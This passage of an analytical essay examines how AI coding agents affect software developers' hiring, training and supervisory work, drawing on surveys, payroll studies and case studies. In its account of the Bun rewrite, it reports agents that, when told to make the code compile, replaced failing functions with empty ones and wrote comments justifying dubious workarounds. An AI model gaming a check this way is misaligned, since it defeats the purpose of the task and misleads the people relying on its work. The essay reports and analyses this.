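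Indeed's figures on applications for entry-level jobs suggest that some experienced people may have since begun to seek more junior work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that people with at least three years' experience sent 76 percent of these applications in May 2026. People with ten or more years' experience sent 30 percent, more than any other group. Some of them may be changing careers. But if experienced software developers are also applying for entry-level jobs, a displaced mid-level developer might stay in the occupation by taking a job that would otherwise have gone to a beginner.

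The best information on people who never got in covers graduates of all subjects. In Revelio Labs' *Was 2025 Really the Worst Year To Graduate?* (2026), which uses online career profiles, 36.6 percent of the class of 2025 reported starting a job in the year they graduated, a share that has been falling since the class of 2023. The share whose first job matched their subject fell from over 25 percent for the class of 2022 to about 20 percent for the class of 2025, and starting pay after inflation also dropped. The share going straight to graduate school rose from under 11 percent in 2020 to over 12 percent, but this increase accounts for few of the graduates who did not report starting a job.

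People may not list a job on their profile if they regard it as a stopgap, so the true fall in matching could be larger. But 2022 was an unusually good year to graduate, and some of the decline is a return to normal.

Nobody has yet tracked the people whom AI-adopting firms turned away, as Ide notes. Raymond and Dillon suggest that these people may have gone to other firms or other kinds of work, but list what became of them as an open question, along with the effect on smaller firms.

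Smaller firms do not appear to have hired everyone the large ones turned away. If they had, entry-level hiring across the whole market would have held up, and it has not. Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, a post from a company that sells programming courses, reports LinkedIn figures for December 2025. Entry-level hiring of software engineers was at 78 percent of its 2016 average, and hiring at all levels was at 93 percent.

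The other source is *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper that uses employers' records, grouped by industry and state. In the groups most exposed to AI, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell quickly after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell 12 percent over ten quarters. These totals would not change if a young developer joined a small firm instead of a large one in the same industry and state, but they would fall if the developer took a job at a hospital instead of a software company. Most developers work outside the software industry, so moves to other industries could be important, but the study can't measure them.

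The evidence supports premise 5 better for beginners than for experienced developers. Even for beginners, though, it shows only that fewer are getting in now, and we can't infer from it how many will get in later.

### What a bad start or a layoff costs

In 2012 Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less than they otherwise would have. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If it shrank at a steady rate, the total would be about 45 percent of one year's pay, or $36,000 for someone who would have earned $80,000 a year.

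Losing an established job costs more. In 1993 Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms had lasting losses of about 25 percent of their previous earnings each year. In 2011 Steven Davis and von Wachter estimated that men who lose a steady job in a mass layoff when national unemployment is below 6 percent, as it is now, lose the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following two decades. The loss is 2.8 years' earnings when unemployment is above 8 percent.

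These estimates probably overstate what a laid-off senior developer would lose. Many of the Pennsylvania workers had skills that were worth most to the employer they had just left, while a developer can use the same programming language almost anywhere. But if AI reduces the value of programming skills, it does so at every employer, so moving to another firm won't restore the old salary.

The estimates may be too low for beginners. Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* quotes the labour economist Larry Katz as saying the market is "clearly feeling like a recession for young college graduates", although the economy isn't in one. Graduates who start in a recession largely catch up by moving to better employers once hiring recovers, but that requires jobs for people with a year or two of unimpressive experience. Boot.dev calculates that software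 advertisements on Indeed have risen 33 percent since their low point in May 2025, but the recovery in job advertisements generally has favoured senior posts. In the Census Bureau's comparison by subject, graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI started on earnings 13 percent lower, a larger loss than the 9 percent in the Canadian study.

Underemployment also tends to last. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *More Than Half Of Recent 4-Year College Grads Are Underemployed* reports that 52 percent of American graduates were underemployed a year after finishing and 45 percent after ten years. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis in which nearly three quarters of those underemployed at first were still underemployed a decade later. If the two sets of figures are comparable, only about one in seven graduates who started in a graduate-level job were underemployed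 ten years later.

The first job may not cause all of this difference. Graduates with weaker grades or less marketable subjects are more likely to start in a job below their qualifications, and they would probably have earned less anyway. Computer science graduates are less likely than most to start in such jobs, so the average may be too pessimistic for them.

### Who is most at risk

Developers under 25 are the most likely to lose out, but people over 40 may find it hardest to recover from a job loss. In the 365 Data Science study, those aged 40 to 60 struggled most to find new work. They also have fewer years left to rebuild their earnings. Payroll data can therefore show an age group growing even though the few members who lose their jobs do badly.

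A degree protects young people less than it used to. The College Fix reports that the unemployment gap between graduates and people with less education is the narrowest in 30 years. Among juniors at firms that adopted AI, graduates of middle-ranking universities lost the most.

The type of work also matters. The Copilot study showed that beginners who mainly write code are more exposed than those who run servers and networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, cites a study of freelance work in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent.

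Developers as a group are probably well placed to cope compared with other workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Continuing Ed Update (2026) reproduces a summary of research for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which considered workers' savings, age, local job opportunities and breadth of skills. Of 37.1 million highly exposed American workers, 26.5 million were in jobs whose holders could, on average, manage a change of work. Another 6.1 million, 86 percent of them women, were in jobs whose holders on average could not, mostly clerical and administrative ones. Developers' high pay and broad skills should put most of them in the larger group, but a new graduate with debts and no experience has few of these advantages.

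The risk also varies between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a Danish study that found no link between AI and overall employment, and a British one that found highly exposed firms slowed hiring, especially of juniors. In France, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, hiring of young people on permanent contracts fell in highly exposed jobs, but fewer of their contracts ended, so those who already had jobs became more secure. These studies cover only rich countries. India could have more to lose, because its large outsourcing firms have traditionally hired graduates in bulk to write code to foreign clients' specifications.

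## How the remaining jobs change

The work of developers who keep their jobs, or find one despite the weak market, will differ from what developers did in 2022. Premise 6 is that they will supervise coding agents, much as a tech lead supervises people. There is good evidence of a shift in this direction, though it has gone further in some AI companies than in the occupation as a whole. It is less clear how many supervisors firms will need, or how long people will do the supervising.

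### Tech leads and people who direct agents

Most of a tech lead's duties have a counterpart in working with agents.

| Duty | With a team of people | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Gives each person a piece that suits them and may teach them something | Cuts the work into pieces that agents can finish without interfering with each other |
| Specifying | Explains the goal and relies on people to ask about the rest | Writes down background that a colleague would already know |
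| Designing | Chooses a structure, often after arguing with the team | Chooses a structure, often from options an agent proposes |
| Reviewing | Reads changes from people whose habits are familiar | Faces as many changes as the agents can produce |
| Answering for the result | Shares responsibility with whoever wrote the code | Carries it alone |

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many said their role was shifting from writing code to managing AI. One estimated that more than 70 percent of their work was now reviewing and revising code, and another expected to be accountable for "the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Explaining a task to Claude could be harder than explaining it to a colleague. One engineer's biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem". Claude lacked the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's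 program worked, so doing the task was sometimes quicker than explaining it.

Supervising agents differs most from being a tech lead in that agents need no mentoring. A good lead explains a junior's mistakes partly so that the junior can take on harder work next year. The person in charge of an agent responds to its mistakes by rewriting its instructions, which is quicker and can correct every agent at once, but doesn't train anyone to be a future tech lead.

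Agents also have no careers to worry about and don't fall out with each other. Some team leads fail because they are bad at dealing with people, and they might do well with agents. The failed leads whom the blogger 0x4d44 describes may therefore be too pessimistic a guide.

The amount of code is a bigger problem, because agents can write faster than anyone reads. A lead with four or five developers can usually keep up with reading their work because people write slowly. With agents, the lead also can't rely on a teammate to explain the code, since nobody on the team had to think it through. Some of the Anthropic engineers spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, and they said the extra time went to cleaning up its code and understanding something they hadn't written.

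### One feature from request to release

Suppose an online shop's customer service team asks for a feature that lets customers change their delivery date. Someone has to find out what should happen if the van has already left, and whether the courier company's system accepts changes. Someone then decides where to store the new date and which parts of the program will use it. After that, someone has to write and test the code, have a colleague review it, release it, and watch for errors for a few days.

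A developer who uses agents still has the same conversations with customer service and the courier, but writes a fuller description that includes the awkward cases. An agent then writes and tests the code. The developer reads the result, sends it back at least once, and releases it. The hours in the table are invented.

| Step | Hours by hand | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what people want | 4 | 4 |
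| Design | 4 | 3 |
| Dividing up and specifying the work | 1 | 3 |
| Writing the code | 16 | 1 |
| Testing and fixing | 8 | 2 |
| Review | 2 | 5 |
| Release and monitoring | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 38 | 21 |

Writing and testing fall from 63 percent of the hours to 14 percent. Design, specification and review together rise from 18 percent to 52 percent, so the job looks much more like a tech lead's. Yet the developer is only 1.8 times as productive. Even if agents did all the writing and testing and added no work elsewhere, 14 hours of other work would remain, and the developer would be at most 2.7 times as productive. Engineers whom Second Thoughts interviewed in 2025 also said that AI sped up their coding but did little for specifications, testing and meetings, so their overall gain was much smaller than the headline figures.

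Developers may not do all of the remaining work. Second Thoughts found that the largest gains went to people who were not engineers by job title but knew enough to handle small coding tasks with AI, such as product managers, who decide what a product should do. Several interviewees said the number of product managers per engineer was rising at their companies. In the delivery example, a product manager could take over the first four hours and perhaps the specification too. If that becomes common, developers may share the job of supervising agents with other occupations.

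### How far the work has changed

In September 2026, more than 40 percent of new pull requests on GitHub began as a coding agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The figure also doesn't measure how much of each draft a person then rewrote.

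The growth in pull requests with no detected agent suggests that GitHub misses quite a lot of AI use. Detected agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. By rough arithmetic, pull requests with no detected agent rose from about 90 million to about 160 million over the same six months. It seems more likely that agents or assistants helped with many of these than that people opened that many more by hand.

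Agents' share also depends on which projects one counts. AI World found that it rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026 in a million code repositories. That growth is fast, but 10 percent is well below the share across GitHub as a whole.

Surveys suggest that many developers still write most of their code. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey by the job site DevITJobs with 15,729 responses across Europe. In it, 45 percent of respondents write half of their code or less, including 16 percent who write under a tenth. That leaves as many as 55 percent who write more than half, even though 94 percent said their workplace uses AI tools. The share of code someone writes is a poor guide to how they spend their time. If a developer who used to code two days a week hands nine tenths of that work to an agent, less than two days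 of their week changes.

The technology company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the United States and four European countries. Respondents complained of a shift from writing code to managing agents, a continuing "verification tax", and a squeeze on people in mid-career (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*). Three in ten said AI was already hurting their career progression. These are opinions, but the mid-career complaint is interesting because payroll data reveal little about that group.

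Even at Anthropic, supervision in 2025 was mostly hands-on. Employees surveyed said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or dull, and to keep design work and anything that required knowledge of the organisation. The survey was not anonymous, and keen users were probably more likely to respond. Several generations of models have since replaced the company's best at the time, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

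An earlier study found developers moving in the opposite direction. In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and colleagues reported on open-source developers who got free access to Copilot because their projects ranked above a cut-off. Those with access did about 12 percent more coding and about a quarter less project management than developers just below the cut-off, and they worked more on their own. The researchers thought AI might flatten hierarchies, because people who can solve more problems alone need less coordinating.

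This is better evidence of cause than any of the surveys, because developers on either side of the cut-off were otherwise much alike. But it covers 2022 to 2024, before coding agents. An assistant helps developers only while they are coding, which gives them a reason to code more, whereas an agent works while they do something else. So the two sets of findings are compatible, and premise 6 applies much better to agents than to assistants.

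### Rewrites led by one engineer

For decades, experienced engineers advised against rewriting a large program from scratch. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how such a rewrite usually goes. A team expects to need nine months, but colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the new one has to catch up. The team finishes after about 18 months if it is lucky, and only by persuading everyone to stop adding features for the last two months.

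In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in a programming language called Zig. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the team wanted to move to the language Rust because it prevents many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, which comes to about $408,000 before benefits at the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median pay for developers.

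Sumner did the work of a tech lead. Sumner spent the first three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical Zig code into Rust, which produced a written guide for the agents, and then tested the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. After that, Sumner mostly watched, read samples, and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

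A couple of minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a copy of the code were undoing each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the program to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Others wrote long comments justifying dubious workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Spotting the workarounds took someone who knew what the code was supposed to do. The developer Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

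Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, whereas a new feature such as the delivery date has no old version to compare it with. A suite of tests in a third language also made more than a million checks on each type of computer. Even so, 19 known faults got through, most of them from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The team has since fixed them all.

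GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer and kept people more closely involved. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a move to 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with people reviewing the changes and GitHub releasing new versions throughout. One engineer drove most of the work with support from a team, but headlines gave the credit to that engineer and $120,000 worth of AI, as Jovanović (2026) notes with some scepticism in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

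These projects are extra work rather than jobs lost. Sumner writes that Bun would never have put three engineers on a rewrite for a year, and would realistically have gone on fixing bugs one by one. Toub likewise says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord. The Anthropic employees estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. This extra demand counts against premise 2, though it takes far fewer people than the same work would have taken by hand.

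### How much one person can check

If a developer needs 30 minutes to check a change and has six hours a day to do so, they can check at most 12 changes a day, however many agents are running. If each agent takes two hours to produce a change, four agents fill the developer's day, and a fifth only lengthens the queue of unchecked changes.

Twelve is optimistic, because it leaves out time for specifying the work and for changes that need a second look. With H minutes in the working day, s minutes to specify each change, r minutes for each review, and a share f of reviews that end with the developer sending the code back, the number of finished changes is

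N = H / (s + r / (1 − f))

If a quarter of reviews end that way, the limit drops from 12 to 9. If specifying takes another 20 minutes a change, it drops to 6.

Thirty minutes isn't much time to review a large change. A study of code reviews at Cisco in the 2000s found that reviewers caught fewer faults once they went faster than about 500 lines an hour, or roughly eight a minute. The table shows how fast people would have had to read to check every line in three agent-led projects, reading six hours a day. OpenAI reports that in the first project, three engineers directed its Codex agent for five months and merged about 1,500 pull requests.

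| Project | Lines of code | Readers | Time available | Lines per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex-built program | About 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 months | 9 |
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | 800,000 | 1 | 14.5 weeks | 31 |
| Bun | 1,009,272 | 1 | 11 days | 255 |

The OpenAI team could just about have read all its code carefully if it had done nothing else. One person could not have read GitHub's code properly, although several reviewers might have. Nobody could have read Bun's in the time available. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a Microsoft project in which a team of nine had 1,211 pull requests in a single day. That is about 135 per person, or less than four minutes for each pull request in an eight-hour day.

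Teams that go past the limit have stopped reading every line. Sumner relied on the tests and the reviewing agents, and checked by hand whether those agents were catching real discrepancies. Supervising the checking process instead of each line lets one person cover far more code, but some faults will reach users before anyone sees them. That may be acceptable for a crash in a developer tool, but it would not be for an error in a hospital's drug-dosing software.

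Most developers still check AI's work directly. In the DevITJobs survey, 59 percent said they always do and only 4 percent said they trust it completely. Agents' pull requests are also more work to check because more of them change several files (87 percent, compared with 79 percent of other pull requests, according to Rojas). That fits the longer reviews Chen and Stratton found.

The extra checking falls mainly on experienced people. In 2025 Feiyang Xu and colleagues found that after Copilot's introduction, output in open-source projects rose mostly among less experienced contributors. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code, and their output of original code fell by 19 percent. This fits the idea that AI turns seniors into supervisors, but the reason is discouraging, since other people's code needed more rework.

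The evidence on quality is mixed. AI World found that the share of rejected contributions fell as agents' contributions grew, so average quality may not have fallen. But maintainers also reported more invalid bug reports and attacks on important packages, and AI World says they have to check more code by hand than ever. Many of these packages have only one or two volunteer maintainers. A volunteer who spends an hour each evening checking changes, at 30 minutes each, can check 14 a week. That is enough if 10 arrive each week, but if 20 arrive, the backlog grows by six every week.

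Across the whole occupation, though, review capacity is not yet scarce. Spending 30 minutes reviewing each of September's 110 million agent-drafted pull requests would have taken about 440,000 people working full time. That is around 1.5 percent of the world's software engineers, based on a rough estimate of 30 million cited in Second Thoughts. Many of those pull requests also belong to hobby projects that nobody reviews. Limited review capacity matters most for teams that already use agents heavily, and the number of such teams is growing quickly.

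### Whether AI could do the supervising

As long as people have to review each change, the limit on how many changes a developer can finish protects jobs as well as slowing developers down. A firm that wants twice as many changes needs about twice as many supervisors. In the example where a developer finishes six changes a day, suppose AI reviewers cut the human review from 30 minutes to 5. The developer could then finish 13.5 a day, and the firm would need fewer than half as many people for the same output. If people stopped reviewing altogether, the limit would be 18, and the only human work left would be specifying what to build.

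AI has already taken over parts of each duty. At Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1 to 10 percent between February and August 2025, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These figures don't prove that people did less design themselves, because the total number of sessions also changed. But the engineers who kept design for themselves said that the boundary between what they kept and what they delegated moved whenever the models improved. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code sessions found that Claude was taking on more complex and more valuable tasks.

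Software also does some of the coordinating. In the Bun project, an automated procedure divided about 16,000 compiler errors among the 64 agents. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes Copilot Fusion, a new GitHub system that chooses which AI model should handle each step of a coding task. Other GitHub automations can learn from their results and propose changes to how they work for a developer to approve.

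Reviewing agents can find faults that a tired person would miss. In the Bun rewrite, an agent wrote code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. A second agent, which saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong, found the error and explained it. More developers now think AI could take over their job within five years. Their share in the DevITJobs survey rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in the latest survey.

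The case for human reviewers depends on whether they find faults that AI reviewers don't. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten independently, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they have the same blind spots, one in ten still does. In the Bun project, the authors and reviewers were all copies of Claude, so shared blind spots are a real worry. The 19 faults that escaped might be an example, but a person comparing two lines that look identical could easily have missed them too.

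Human supervision was more clearly useful when whole groups of agents went wrong together, as with the empty functions. Sumner noticed that the agents were meeting the literal request while defeating its purpose. Better models may make that mistake less often, but they may also make subtler versions of it that would take more expertise to spot.

Specification is probably the hardest duty to automate. An agent can ask customer service what should happen when the van has already left. But if customer service wants to promise a refund and finance refuses, somebody with authority has to choose. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that the outer layers of software work will stay with people relies heavily on cases like this. Such cases may not protect developers' jobs, though, because the person with authority could be a product manager.

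Kapoor and Narayanan also cite accountability as a reason to keep humans in charge, since customers and regulators want a person to answer for a failure. This supports expecting some human supervisors but gives little reason to expect many. Of the arguments for keeping humans in charge, it leads most directly to a senior few, because one engineer can sign for ten changes a day or for a thousand. Unless the law or an insurer requires engineers to read the changes they sign for, accountability alone would need only a small number of them.

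If people keep both review and specification, those supervising AI don't need to be especially senior. In the Claude Code sessions, intermediate expertise was enough for most of the gain. Raymond and Dillon found that juniors made up a larger share of hires in roles with less coding, which suggests that some beginners can find jobs. If AI also takes over most of the reviewing and design, experience protects people much less, as in the earlier example where seniors lost half their hours.

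Firms could get an early indication of which is happening by recording how many serious faults human reviewers find in changes that have already passed tests and AI review. If reviewers keep finding them, human supervision is worth paying for, but if they hardly ever do, firms will have little reason to keep paying for it except where a contract or regulator requires it.

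## How beginners will become experienced developers

If human supervisors stay worth paying for, someone will have to replace the current ones when they retire. Premise 7 is that beginners won't be able to replace them, because AI does the simple work that used to turn beginners into experts, and that the split will therefore last. Whether it lasts depends on why firms trained juniors in the first place, how well people can learn with AI, and how soon a shortage of seniors would make employers reconsider.

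### Who pays for training

Most of what a junior developer learns is useful at almost any firm that writes software, so training one also prepares that person to work for a rival. Ide cites research by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues, who used office closures and a later return to the office at a large American company to study the effects of sitting together. Younger engineers who worked near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms then became more likely to hire them away.

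Every employer benefits from a supply of experienced developers, but each pays the full cost of the developers it trains. Each therefore has a reason to leave the training to others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm pays a junior $80,000 a year. The junior does routine work worth $60,000 and takes up $30,000 of seniors' time, so the firm loses $50,000 a year. After two years the junior is trained and brings in $40,000 a year more than their pay. The firm then needs two and a half years to recover the $100,000 it lost. A rival that spent nothing on the training can immediately offer the developer almost $40,000 a year more and still make a profit.

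Juniors gain the most from training and could in principle pay for it themselves. But few beginners have the money, and lenders are reluctant to provide it because they can't repossess what someone has learned. An employer who trained a junior in return for a share of their later earnings would also find that claim hard to enforce. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) describes juniors as compensating employers for training by doing menial tasks.

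AI reduces the value of the junior's routine work. If AI can do that work for $10,000 a year, the firm has no reason to value it at more than $10,000. The junior then costs the firm $100,000 a year net, and the firm needs five years to recover the money instead of two and a half.

AI can also make a trained developer more valuable, which gives firms more reason to train one. Rayo described the two effects to Kellogg Insight (2026), a business school magazine, as a race: "One shrinks profits, the other one grows profits". In the example, the firm is back to two and a half years if the trained developer brings in $80,000 a year more than their pay. But the firm has to keep that gain, and rivals will also bid for a more valuable developer.

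### How good AI can get before training stops paying

Garicano and Rayo model how one expert trains one junior. The junior can't pay up front or credibly promise to pay later, so the expert hands over knowledge gradually and keeps what the junior produces in the meantime. AI's effect on this arrangement depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it altogether.

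A stripped-down version of the problem shows where e comes from. Let a trained developer produce one unit a year, and a junior who knows a share x of the trade produce x. The junior works for bare living costs and could leave at any time to earn x elsewhere. If training lasts T years and both sides discount the future at a rate r, the junior stays only as long as the share learned by year t is no more than

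x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

If the expert taught faster than this, the junior would leave. The junior's output during training is worth T × e^(−rT) to the expert today, where T is the length of training in years and r is the annual discount rate. That value is largest when T equals 1/r, so at a discount rate of 20 percent, training lasts five years. The expert teaches 1/e of the knowledge, or about 37 percent, at the start and spreads the rest over the training period.

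If AI can do the work of anyone who knows less than 30 percent of the trade, the ratio is 3.3 and nothing changes, because juniors already start above that level. If AI reaches 50 percent, the ratio is 2. The expert then has to teach half the trade at once, because AI can do the work of a junior who knows less, and the junior stays only three and a half years to learn the rest. At 80 percent, training lasts about thirteen months and the expert's gain has roughly halved. A gain that small may not cover the costs of recruiting, which this version of the model leaves out.

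In another version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo define the ratio as the value of what a trained worker produces with AI, divided by the value of what AI produces alone. Better AI can raise both values, so the ratio can rise or fall. If AI reaches half the level of a trained developer but also makes trained developers 50 percent more productive, the ratio is 3 and training continues.

Nobody has measured the ratio for software. The assumption that fits software development worst is that juniors already earn next to nothing. Beginner developers earn far more than living costs, so firms could make training profitable again by offering them less. They don't seem to be doing that, since advertised entry-level pay in jobs exposed to AI has at least kept up with pay elsewhere.

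### More output now, less expertise later

Ide's model covers a whole economy, and in it things can go wrong even if no beginner loses a job. People spend one period of their lives as novices and the next as experts. Each expert runs one project, which has a fixed list of routine tasks. Machines do some of them, and several novices do the rest. A novice who works with an expert ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts therefore multiply, and output grows from one generation to the next by a factor of

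(novices per expert)^θ

where θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are less rare.

In Ide's illustration, each expert has 1.7 novices and θ is 0.5, so output grows by 30 percent a period. When machines become able to do more of the routine work, each expert needs only 1.2 novices, and output immediately jumps by 68 percent. Part of the jump comes from machines doing the tasks better than novices did. The rest comes from novices the best experts no longer need. They go to work for less skilled experts, who can then start projects of their own. But those novices now learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves, so growth drops to about 10 percent a period. Compared with an economy that never automated, output is 41 percent higher after one period, 19 percent higher after two, about the same after three and 16 percent lower after four. Ide discounts the future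 as if a period lasted ten years, so the loss would take around thirty years to appear.

All the novices in the illustration still find work and become experts, though less skilled ones. This is worrying for software, but it isn't a split between a senior few and a displaced majority. Some novices are left without work only if automation goes so far that each expert needs fewer than one novice.

The result also depends on how many projects an expert can run. If AI saves experts enough time to run more than 1.42 times as many projects, the best of them end up with more novices than before, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence suggests this isn't happening, either because current AI saves too little time or because experts have limited attention.

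Two further assumptions probably make the decline too steep. Novices in the basic model learn only from the expert they work with, and they copy that expert exactly. In practice, developers also learn from documentation, open-source projects and each other.

### What a smaller intake does over thirty years

A cut in junior hiring reaches the senior ranks slowly. If an industry hires ten juniors a year, and each takes five years to become senior and then works for another 25, it will have a steady 250 seniors. If hiring drops to five a year, the number of seniors stays the same for the first five years, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming senior. After that, five people become senior each year while ten retire.

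Whether this causes a shortage depends on how many seniors the industry needs. That number rises with demand for software and falls as AI makes each senior more productive. The table shows three possibilities.

| Years after the cut | Seniors available | Needed if demand grows 2% a year faster than productivity | Needed if both grow equally | Needed if productivity grows 2% a year faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
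| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 250 | 276 | 250 | 226 |
| 15 | 200 | 336 | 250 | 186 |
| 30 | 125 | 453 | 250 | 138 |

In the last column, halving the intake is nearly the right decision, because an industry that kept hiring ten juniors a year would have 250 seniors after thirty years but work for only 138. In the first column, even ten juniors a year would have been far too few.

Employers can't yet know which column they are in. Demand for software has outgrown productivity for two decades, which favours the first column, but AI that could do most reviewing and design would point to the last column or beyond it. A firm that expects such AI within five years has little reason to start training anyone now. If the firm is wrong, the industry will find out only after the training should have begun.

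Halving the intake is also a larger cut than the records show so far, since the number of American developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth. If the intake fell by a fifth and stayed at that level, the industry would have 230 seniors after fifteen years and 200 after thirty.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The count assumes that juniors still become senior in five years. AI might speed that up or slow it down, and the best experiment with programmers suggests it can slow it down. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a Python library they had never used. A random half could consult an AI assistant in a side panel. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

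The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. On average, they learned less without saving much time.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain its code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 percent or more. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't test what people remembered later. The tool was an assistant, and someone who hands the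 whole task to an agent may learn even less.

A well-designed AI tool can help beginners learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students taught by an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning classroom. The tutor made students work through the reasoning themselves instead of giving them answers. But the researchers tested the students immediately after the lessons, so a later test without the tutor might have had different results.

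Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than classmates without one, but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without chatbots. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice and about as well as those classmates in the exam, so the careful design prevented the harm but didn't make them better at mathematics.

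People are bad judges of how much they have learned, which makes gaps in their learning hard to correct. In a 2024 study of novice programmers by James Prather and colleagues, AI tools helped the stronger students but made things harder for the weaker ones, who often believed they had done well. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2025 said that AI helped them learn faster, though some feared losing the deeper competence they need to supervise it. The experiments support that fear more than they support the claim of faster learning.

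### Students and seniors in South Korea

Laboratory tasks last about an hour, but becoming a senior developer takes years. To learn about this longer process, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026 for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* Six were engineers with at least six years' experience. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work and had taken university courses both before and after ChatGPT appeared.

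Most of the seniors said they now use AI for the small jobs they used to give juniors. A start-up founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. The founder asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription" (about $70). The founder had learned the trade by doing such menial work, and said nobody had a solution to the question of who would become the next senior.

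An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI as an addition. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that juniors lose their work most easily at firms without a formal training scheme, where managers assign work by cost alone. If so, the effect should appear at start-ups sooner than at large companies. However, the firms that adopted AI in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study are mostly large, and junior employment fell at those firms too.

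The students described pressure to use AI at university. One had meant to do assignments unaided, but everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect marks, and the university graded students against each other. The same student got equal grades in two related courses but felt that only the first, on machine learning, had taught much, while the second "just felt like I got better at using GPT". Several students could no longer tell what they didn't know. One of the seniors gave almost the same account, saying that what makes a senior is knowing how not to do the work, which people learn from bad examples.

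The study supports the idea that beginners are missing something, but gives little evidence of how common the problem is. It recruited interviewees through personal contacts and included no employed juniors, so its account of juniors at work comes from seniors. South Korea may also be an extreme case. Its workers took up AI unusually fast, large technology firms there have mostly stopped recruiting graduates in annual cohorts, and strong job protection shifts the burden of any adjustment onto newcomers.

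### Whether the supply of experts could recover

One reply to premise 7 is that beginners will learn by directing agents. A person who supervises agents from the first week sees more designs and failures in a year than a junior used to see in three, and can ask for an explanation of each. One of the Korean seniors expected children who grow up building things with AI to start work "already at a senior level", but did not extend this optimism to today's graduates, who are "a bit in-between".

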